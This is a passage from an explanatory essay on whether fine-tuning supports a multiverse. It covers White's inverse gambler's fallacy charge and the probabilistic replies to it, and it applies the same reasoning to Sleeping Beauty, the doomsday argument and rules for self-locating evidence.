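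Goff also objects to the calculation in case N. If Alpha could have had any constants, what makes it Alpha must be a haecceity, a bare identity with no qualities. Goff sees no reason to think the number of possible haecceities is finite. If it is infinite, the probability that Alpha's is among any finite number of universes is "1/∞", whether there is one universe or a million, so Alpha's existence no longer supports many universes. Goff makes the same objection to treating one's own existence as evidence, since infinitely many other people might have existed instead.

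This undermines the use of case N's figures for universes, but it doesn't show that Alpha's existence is neutral. If both probabilities are zero, their ratio is undefined rather than equal to 1. Infinity is also a problem for fine-tuning itself, because a constant might take infinitely many values. Goff mentions a possible solution by the philosopher Robin Collins, who considers only the values for which physicists can tell whether life would be possible. We can't do the same for haecceities, because they have no features we could use to narrow them down.

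Other critics of White have questioned whether our universe, Alpha, could have had different constants. If it could not, then more universes make it more likely that a universe with Alpha's exact constants exists, and that universe would be Alpha. Goff tests this idea against a well-known physical theory of the multiverse. In eternal inflation, space as a whole expands forever at an enormous rate, but the rapid expansion ends in some regions, each of which becomes a "bubble universe". String theory allows about 10^500 arrangements of tiny extra dimensions, each with its own particles and forces. In the version that would explain fine-tuning, random processes determine which arrangement each bubble gets.

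Goff argues that, on this theory, our bubble's identity depends on the region of space it grew from. That region might easily have had other constants, and the number of other regions didn't affect which ones it got. Having our constants isn't enough to make a bubble Alpha, because two bubbles with those constants would be in different places. Boyce adds that White's objection would survive even if Alpha had its constants necessarily. Given that Alpha exists, those constants would then have probability 1 however many universes there were.

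Eternal inflation also exposes a limit of case N. Physicists who already accept that there are many bubbles want to know whether the constants vary between them. Alpha's existence is equally probable either way, so in case N our existence gives no reason to think that the constants vary. If we could have existed in any life-permitting bubble, our existence would be evidence of variation, because variation makes it more likely that at least one such bubble exists. For this question, Bradley therefore does need the claim that we could have existed elsewhere.

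### Other planets and lucky ancestors

In *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument*, Friederich (2018) suggests that the dispute may have no determinate answer. He compares Bradley's urn with an alternative by Klaas Landsman, in which there may be many urns with one ball each, but the observer can draw only from one fixed urn. In that model, drawing a small ball is no evidence of other urns. To choose between the two models, we would have to know whether it is rational to reason as if we could have lived in another universe. Friederich also doubts that case N would persuade White, who could say that we need to explain why our universe permits life, not why it exists.

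Friederich then looks for examples closer to the cosmic case. Life on Earth depends on the planet's size, its chemistry and its distance from the Sun. It seems natural to explain Earth's suitability for life by saying that there are many planets, most of them lifeless, and that we could only have found ourselves on a suitable one. But we have independent evidence of other planets. Without it, a critic could say that Earth's suitability was luck, and that inferring other planets from it would commit the inverse gambler's fallacy.

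The other example is our ancestors over the past 500 million years, every one of whom survived long enough to reproduce. Natural selection explains why organisms in general are well adapted, but not why this particular line never failed. We could explain that by saying we picked these animals out because they left descendants, or we could attribute it to luck. Biologists don't need to choose, because they already know that our ancestors had many siblings who were less fortunate.

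Friederich concludes that accepted standards of rationality may not determine whether the inference to many universes is a fallacy. The examples do show that people can use such explanations without having settled whether the explanations alone would justify the inference. But two coherent positions may not be equally good, and even someone who cannot decide between them does not have to end up neutral. White thinks our evidence leaves the odds of many universes unchanged, and Bradley thinks it raises them, so anyone who gives some weight to each view should raise the odds at least a little.

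## Does the same reasoning work for Sleeping Beauty, doomsday and rival rules?

In the 2012 paper, Bradley applies the method to three more puzzles in which somebody gains self-locating evidence, which is evidence about who, where or when they are. If thinking about selection procedures gave absurd answers to these puzzles, that would be a reason to distrust what it tells us about fine-tuning. Bradley sorts the four cases by whether the evidence came from a random or a biased procedure, and by whether an object with the observed property was certain to exist.

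### Four puzzles in one table

Another urn example shows why both questions matter. Someone tosses a fair coin and puts one ball in the urn if it lands heads, or a small ball and a big ball if it lands tails. In one version, a second toss decides the size of the single ball after heads, so the urn might contain no small ball. In another, the single ball is always small. You then get a small ball from the urn, either through a hole wide enough for any ball (random) or through one too narrow for a big ball (biased).

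Each fraction in the table is the probability of getting a small ball, and the puzzle Bradley assigns to each box is in brackets.

| Procedure | A small ball might not have existed | A small ball was certain to exist |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Heads 1/2, tails 1/2: favours neither (quantum measurement) | Heads 1, tails 1/2: favours one ball (doomsday) |
| Biased | Heads 1/2, tails 1: favours two balls (fine-tuning) | Heads 1, tails 1: favours neither (Sleeping Beauty) |

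Fine-tuning is like the narrow-hole case because there might have been no life-permitting universe, and Bradley holds that we could not have found ourselves in a lifeless one.

The quantum puzzle compares two theories of measurement. On one, a measurement has a single outcome, decided by chance. On the other, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett, the universe branches and every possible outcome occurs in some branch. Suppose you measure a particle's spin and see "up". An up branch was certain to exist if the universe branches, but not if there is a single outcome, so "there is an up branch" seems to favour branching. But "down" would have favoured it too, as would any other observation not certain in advance. Bradley points out that people in ancient times could then have had overwhelming evidence for branching just by thinking of the theory and looking at the weather.

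Bradley avoids this result by treating the procedure as random. After the branching, you might have been in the down branch even though an up branch existed, so the probability that you see "up" is 1/2 on either theory. If "up" has a 70 per cent chance on the single-outcome theory, Everett's followers give the up branch a "weight" of 70 per cent, and your confidence that you are in it should match. Bradley leaves open why weights should guide anyone's confidence, which is a central problem for Everett's followers. But the case shows that Bradley's method doesn't always allow us to replace "this one" with "at least one", the step that White criticized in the argument for many universes.

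According to the doomsday argument, your place in the order of births is evidence that there will be fewer people in total than you would otherwise expect. In Bradley's simplified version, there are either one or two people, each alone in a numbered cubicle, and you learn that you are person 1. Person 1 exists in either case, but if there are two people, you might have been person 2. Your evidence therefore has a probability of 1 if there is one person and 1/2 if there are two, which raises the probability of one person from 1/2 to 2/3. The chances of being either person need not be equal, because any chance of being person 2 means that learning you are person 1 gives some confirmation that there is only one person.

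The conclusion is harder to accept on a larger scale. Isaacs and colleagues imagine a device with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all life on Earth in the year 2200. If it fails, humanity will spread through the universe and last for a billion years. Someone who reasons as if they were a random member of humanity should be nearly certain that the device will work, because they would be very unlikely to find themselves alive this early if it failed. Many philosophers think such results show that the reasoning is faulty, but Bradley defends the doomsday argument.

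### Sleeping Beauty

Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, knowing that a fair coin will determine how often experimenters wake her. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" say 1/2 and "thirders" say 1/3. Bradley argues for 1/2, because it was certain that Beauty would be awake on some day and that she would observe such a day.

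The philosopher Terry Horgan is a thirder. In *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, Horgan (2007) argues that Beauty should first set aside the fact that she is awake. She then has four equally likely possibilities, since the coin may have landed heads or tails and today may be Monday or Tuesday. Being awake rules out the combination of heads and Tuesday, which leaves three possibilities with a probability of 1/3 each. On this view, "I am awake today" is new information for Beauty, even though she knew that she would wake at some point.

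White has a challenge for thirders. In the version that White (2006), in *The generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, describes, the experimenters do not wake Beauty directly but switch on a device that has a chance c of waking her each time. If c is less than 1, she might sleep through the whole experiment, so halfers and thirders can agree that waking gives her some evidence. The probability that she wakes at least once is c after heads and 2c − c² after tails. If she updates on having woken at least once, the probability of heads is

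c / (c + 2c − c²) = 1 / (3 − c).

This is Bradley's formula for a single universe, with c in place of b. When c is 1, the answer is 1/2, as halfers say about the original puzzle. When c is less than 1, Beauty might never have woken, which puts the puzzle in the same category as fine-tuning. As c becomes very small, the answer approaches 1/3.

White objects that the thirders' arguments give 1/3 whatever the value of c. Suppose the experimenters switch the device on once after heads but on each of twenty-five days after tails. If c is 0.1, the probability that Beauty wakes at all is 0.1 after heads and about 0.93 after tails. If c is 1, she is certain to wake either way. White argues that such a large difference should affect her confidence in heads, but on the thirders' arguments it doesn't.

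Horgan accepts that c makes no difference. In the version with one or two wakings, c multiplies the probability of each of the three remaining possibilities, so it cancels. Horgan argues that White is wrong to update on "I am awake at least once" and ignore the stronger "I am awake today".

That is White's own complaint about the argument for many universes, but he can reply that the cases differ. Beauty is there on both days and the device could wake her on either, whereas White thinks no other universe could have contained us. He can therefore consistently accept 1/(3 − c) for Beauty and reject 1/(3 − b) for universes.

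Bradley's position has a less comfortable consequence when Beauty learns that it is Monday. That news was certain if the coin landed heads but had a probability of 1/2 if it landed tails, just like the news that you are person 1. The doomsday reasoning implies that she should raise her confidence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3. But the experimenters need not toss the coin until Monday night, so she could be 2/3 confident that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads. Adam Elga, who introduced the puzzle to philosophers, argued for 1/3 partly on the premise that her confidence in heads should be 1/2 once she knows it is Monday. Anyone who accepts that premise must give up either Bradley's answer to Sleeping Beauty or the doomsday reasoning.

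The philosopher Chris Meacham rejected the doomsday reasoning. In a 2008 theory, which he later modified, learning who or when you are never changes your confidence about anything else, so Beauty's confidence in heads stays at 1/2 before and after she learns that it is Monday. Bradley objects that being person 1 would then be irrelevant to how many people there are, which he finds implausible in such a simple case.

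### Does existing favour a bigger world?

Others resist the doomsday argument with the self-indication assumption, the rule that your own existence favours hypotheses with more observers. In the cubicle example, your existence would make two people twice as probable as one. Learning that you are person 1 then halves those odds, which returns them to their original value.

Bradley objects that the assumption would make your mere existence strong evidence for Everett's theory, because there are vastly more observers if the universe branches than if every measurement has one outcome. In the doomsday case, learning your birth rank cancels the evidence from your existence, but learning which branch you are in favours neither theory, so the support for Everett's theory remains.

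This objection is hard to reconcile with case N, in which our existence alone multiplies the odds of many universes. Bradley restates the idea behind case N in a note to the 2012 paper, but doesn't discuss whether it is compatible with rejecting the self-indication assumption. The paper's main argument avoids this problem because its ratio is 2 − b, so our existence favours a second universe only if life might not have arisen in the first.

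Bradley could try to separate case N from the quantum case by appealing to the weights of branches. These add up to 1 however many branches there are, so branching need not make your existence more probable. Separate universes don't divide a fixed total, and each one is a further chance for Alpha to exist. But defenders of the self-indication assumption could also count observers by weight. The weighted number of observers would then be the same on both theories of measurement, and Bradley's objection to the assumption would fail. Bradley can avoid this problem by giving up case N, but the argument for many universes would then depend on the claim that we could have existed in another universe.

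### Three rules for self-locating evidence

Isaacs and colleagues approach the question through general rules rather than analogies. They compare three rules for adjusting the probabilities of possible worlds in light of evidence about oneself. "Compartmentalized conditionalization", a rule close to Meacham's theory, eliminates the worlds in which nobody has your evidence and keeps the relative odds of the rest unchanged. Self-indication multiplies the probability of each world by the number of people in it who have your evidence. Self-sampling multiplies it by the share of that world's people who have your evidence. One then rescales the results to add up to 1.

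Their example has three equally probable worlds. The first contains a single person in a black room, the second contains a single person in a white room, and the third contains two people in black rooms and one in a white room. You find yourself in a black room.

| Rule | One person, black room | One person, white room | Two in black rooms, one in white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized conditionalization | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
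| Self-indication | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Self-sampling | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |

Isaacs and colleagues find serious objections to compartmentalized conditionalization, self-indication and self-sampling. Suppose that if a coin lands heads, one person sees a red light and two see a green one, and if it lands tails, two see red and one sees green. Seeing red seems to favour tails by two to one, but compartmentalized conditionalization leaves the odds unchanged because somebody sees red in either case. Self-indication favours enormous worlds regardless of the details of one's evidence. Self-sampling leads to the doomsday argument, and its results depend on whether one counts, for instance, ants or supercomputers along with people.

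To apply the rules to fine-tuning, they compare two hypotheses, that there is one universe (starting probability 2/3) and that there are four (1/3). Each universe is a room that is equally likely to be any of four colours and contains at most one person. You again find yourself in a black room. The table gives the factor by which this observation raises the odds of four universes.

| Rule | Every universe is certain to contain a person | Each universe has a 1 in 10 chance of containing one | Final probability of four universes in the 1 in 10 case |
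|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized conditionalization | about 2.7 | about 3.8 | about 0.66 |
| Self-indication | 4 | 4 | about 0.67 |
| Self-sampling | 1 | about 3.4 | about 0.63 |

All three rules favour four universes over one when life is rare. Fine-tuning makes no difference under self-indication. White had suggested that, under this kind of reasoning, fine-tuning would weaken the case for many universes, because each additional universe would add fewer people. Isaacs and colleagues reply that fine-tuning reduces the expected number of people in a single universe by the same proportion, so self-indication still favours four universes over one by a factor of 4.

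Under compartmentalized conditionalization, fine-tuning strengthens the confirmation, but so does any other unlikely detail. For example, the colour of your room favours four universes even when life is certain. Another example compares one universe with 10^100 universes, giving the larger number an initial probability of one in a million. The fact that someone reads a particular 410-page book then makes the larger number practically certain, because that exact text is far more likely to turn up somewhere if there are more universes. Only self-sampling makes the confirmation in the table depend on fine-tuning.

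These rules also connect the argument for many universes with Sleeping Beauty. If we compare one universe with two and leave out the colours, compartmentalized conditionalization and self-sampling both give Bradley's ratio of 2 − b. Self-indication gives 2, which corresponds to Horgan's answer of 1/3 for every value of c.

### Reasoning as a random observer

Bostrom, who formulated the self-sampling assumption, had a reason for it that is independent of fine-tuning. In *Anthropic Principles*, a chapter of the same 2002 book as *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, Bostrom considers a universe large enough to contain infinitely many black holes. Each black hole emits matter at random, with a minute chance of producing a brain that has any given experience. With infinitely many of them, every possible observation will be made by somebody. For example, somebody will seem to measure the radiation left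 over from the early universe at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, even if its real temperature is 3.1 degrees. If our evidence were only that somebody makes this observation, it would not favour either temperature, because somebody would make it in both cases. But if we reason as random observers, our own measurement of 2.7 degrees favours that temperature, because most people who measure the radiation will get the right answer.

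Schell uses this assumption to answer the promiscuity objection, which says that Bradley's argument and others like it would favour many universes even without fine-tuning. Self-sampling alone doesn't favour many universes. In White's model, Alpha is certain to exist. Suppose that each universe has a 1 in 100 chance of containing observers. Observers are then about 39.5 times more likely to exist somewhere if there are fifty universes than if there is one. But given that there are observers, a random observer is certain to be in Alpha if it is the only universe, and has only a 1/50 chance of being there if there are fifty. The net factor is 39.5/50, or about 0.79, which is slight evidence against fifty universes.

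Schell therefore adds Juhl's assumption that every possible universe has the same chance of existing. Alpha is then fifty times more likely to exist if there are fifty universes, which cancels the 1/50 and leaves a factor of 39.5. In general, if each universe has a probability r of containing observers, the factor for v universes rather than one is

[1 − (1 − r)^v] / r.

If every universe is sure to contain observers, r is 1 and the factor is also 1, so the existence of our universe does not favour many universes. Fine-tuning matters because it makes r small.

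Schell's version requires more physical information than Bradley's does, because it depends on how many observers other constants would produce as well as whether they permit life. The calculation assumes that all life-permitting constants produce the same number of observers on average. If ours produce unusually few, most observers in a large collection of universes would see other constants, and our seeing these ones would count against many universes. Schell shows that this effect could outweigh the confirmation.

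Schell uses the same approach to answer an objection from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. If many universes can explain fine-tuning, they would also seem to explain a poker player's suspiciously good hands, since some honest player somewhere is bound to get them. But successful cheats, Schell replies, are probably more common than honest players who get equally good hands. A random observer of such hands is therefore more likely to be watching a cheat, however many universes there are.

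### What would any acceptable rule imply?

All three rules face objections, but Isaacs and colleagues prove two theorems that limit the prospects for a better rule that gives no support to many universes. They assume that what a universe is like does not depend on the other universes or on how many there are, that identical universes provide their inhabitants with the same evidence, and that we know there is at least one observer. They also assume that our evidence cannot favour one world over another if the inhabited universes in the two worlds match. For example, adding a lifeless universe to a world would not change how well that world fits our evidence.

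Let p be the chance that a universe is inhabited. On these assumptions, their first theorem proves that our evidence favours n universes over one for every n greater than 1 and less than 1/p. For example, when p is 0.1, the probability that exactly one universe is inhabited is 0.18 with two universes and 0.1 with one. Our evidence cannot distinguish an inhabited universe on its own from a matching one with a lifeless companion, so it does not change this ratio of 1.8. If there are two universes, both might be inhabited, and this possibility can only add to the probability of two universes. The evidence therefore raises the odds of two universes by a factor of at least 1.8.

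Their other theorem covers any number of universes, but it also assumes that if every universe were inhabited, our evidence would not favour one universe over many. Isaacs and colleagues do not think every reasonable rule must satisfy this assumption. Self-sampling can violate it if our universe has unusually few inhabitants, a possibility that also causes problems for Schell.

White can escape the first theorem by rejecting the assumption about matching inhabited universes. If only one of two universes is inhabited, White would say that it had only an even chance of being Alpha, and that otherwise we would not exist. That reduces the 0.18 chance of exactly one inhabited universe to 0.09. Adding the 0.01 chance that both are inhabited gives 0.1, the same as for one universe. White's conclusion therefore depends on counting a lifeless universe against a hypothesis because that universe might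 have been ours.

Boyce defends White in *Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence*, a reply to Isaacs and colleagues. Boyce argues that "I exist in a fine-tuned universe" combines several pieces of evidence, including that this universe exists, which White assumes, and that it is fine-tuned. The words "this universe" refer to different universes depending on who uses them, so Boyce calculates a statement's probability in each possible context (a person, a time and a possible world) and takes a weighted average.

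Boyce aims to show that at least one plausible model of this kind supports White. A critic can therefore hold a coherent position by separating this universe's existence from its fine-tuning, even if the theorems are correct. But the model does not show that we ought to separate them, which is what Bradley and White disagree about. Ruyant (2024), in *Indexicality, Bayesian background and self-location in fine-tuning arguments for the multiverse*, likewise holds that the dispute depends on how we distinguish background knowledge from evidence and how we analyse words such as "this".

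A more radical response is to doubt that any rules of this kind are correct. Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that reason never dictates what probabilities to assign to claims purely about one's own place in the world. Adlam draws partly on Bertrand's paradox, in which spreading probability evenly over the possibilities gives different answers depending on how one describes them. This threatens self-sampling and the equal chances in the simplest version of the doomsday argument. The theorems don't assume equal chances, but someone persuaded by Adlam could still ask why reason requires us to treat worlds with matching inhabited universes alike.
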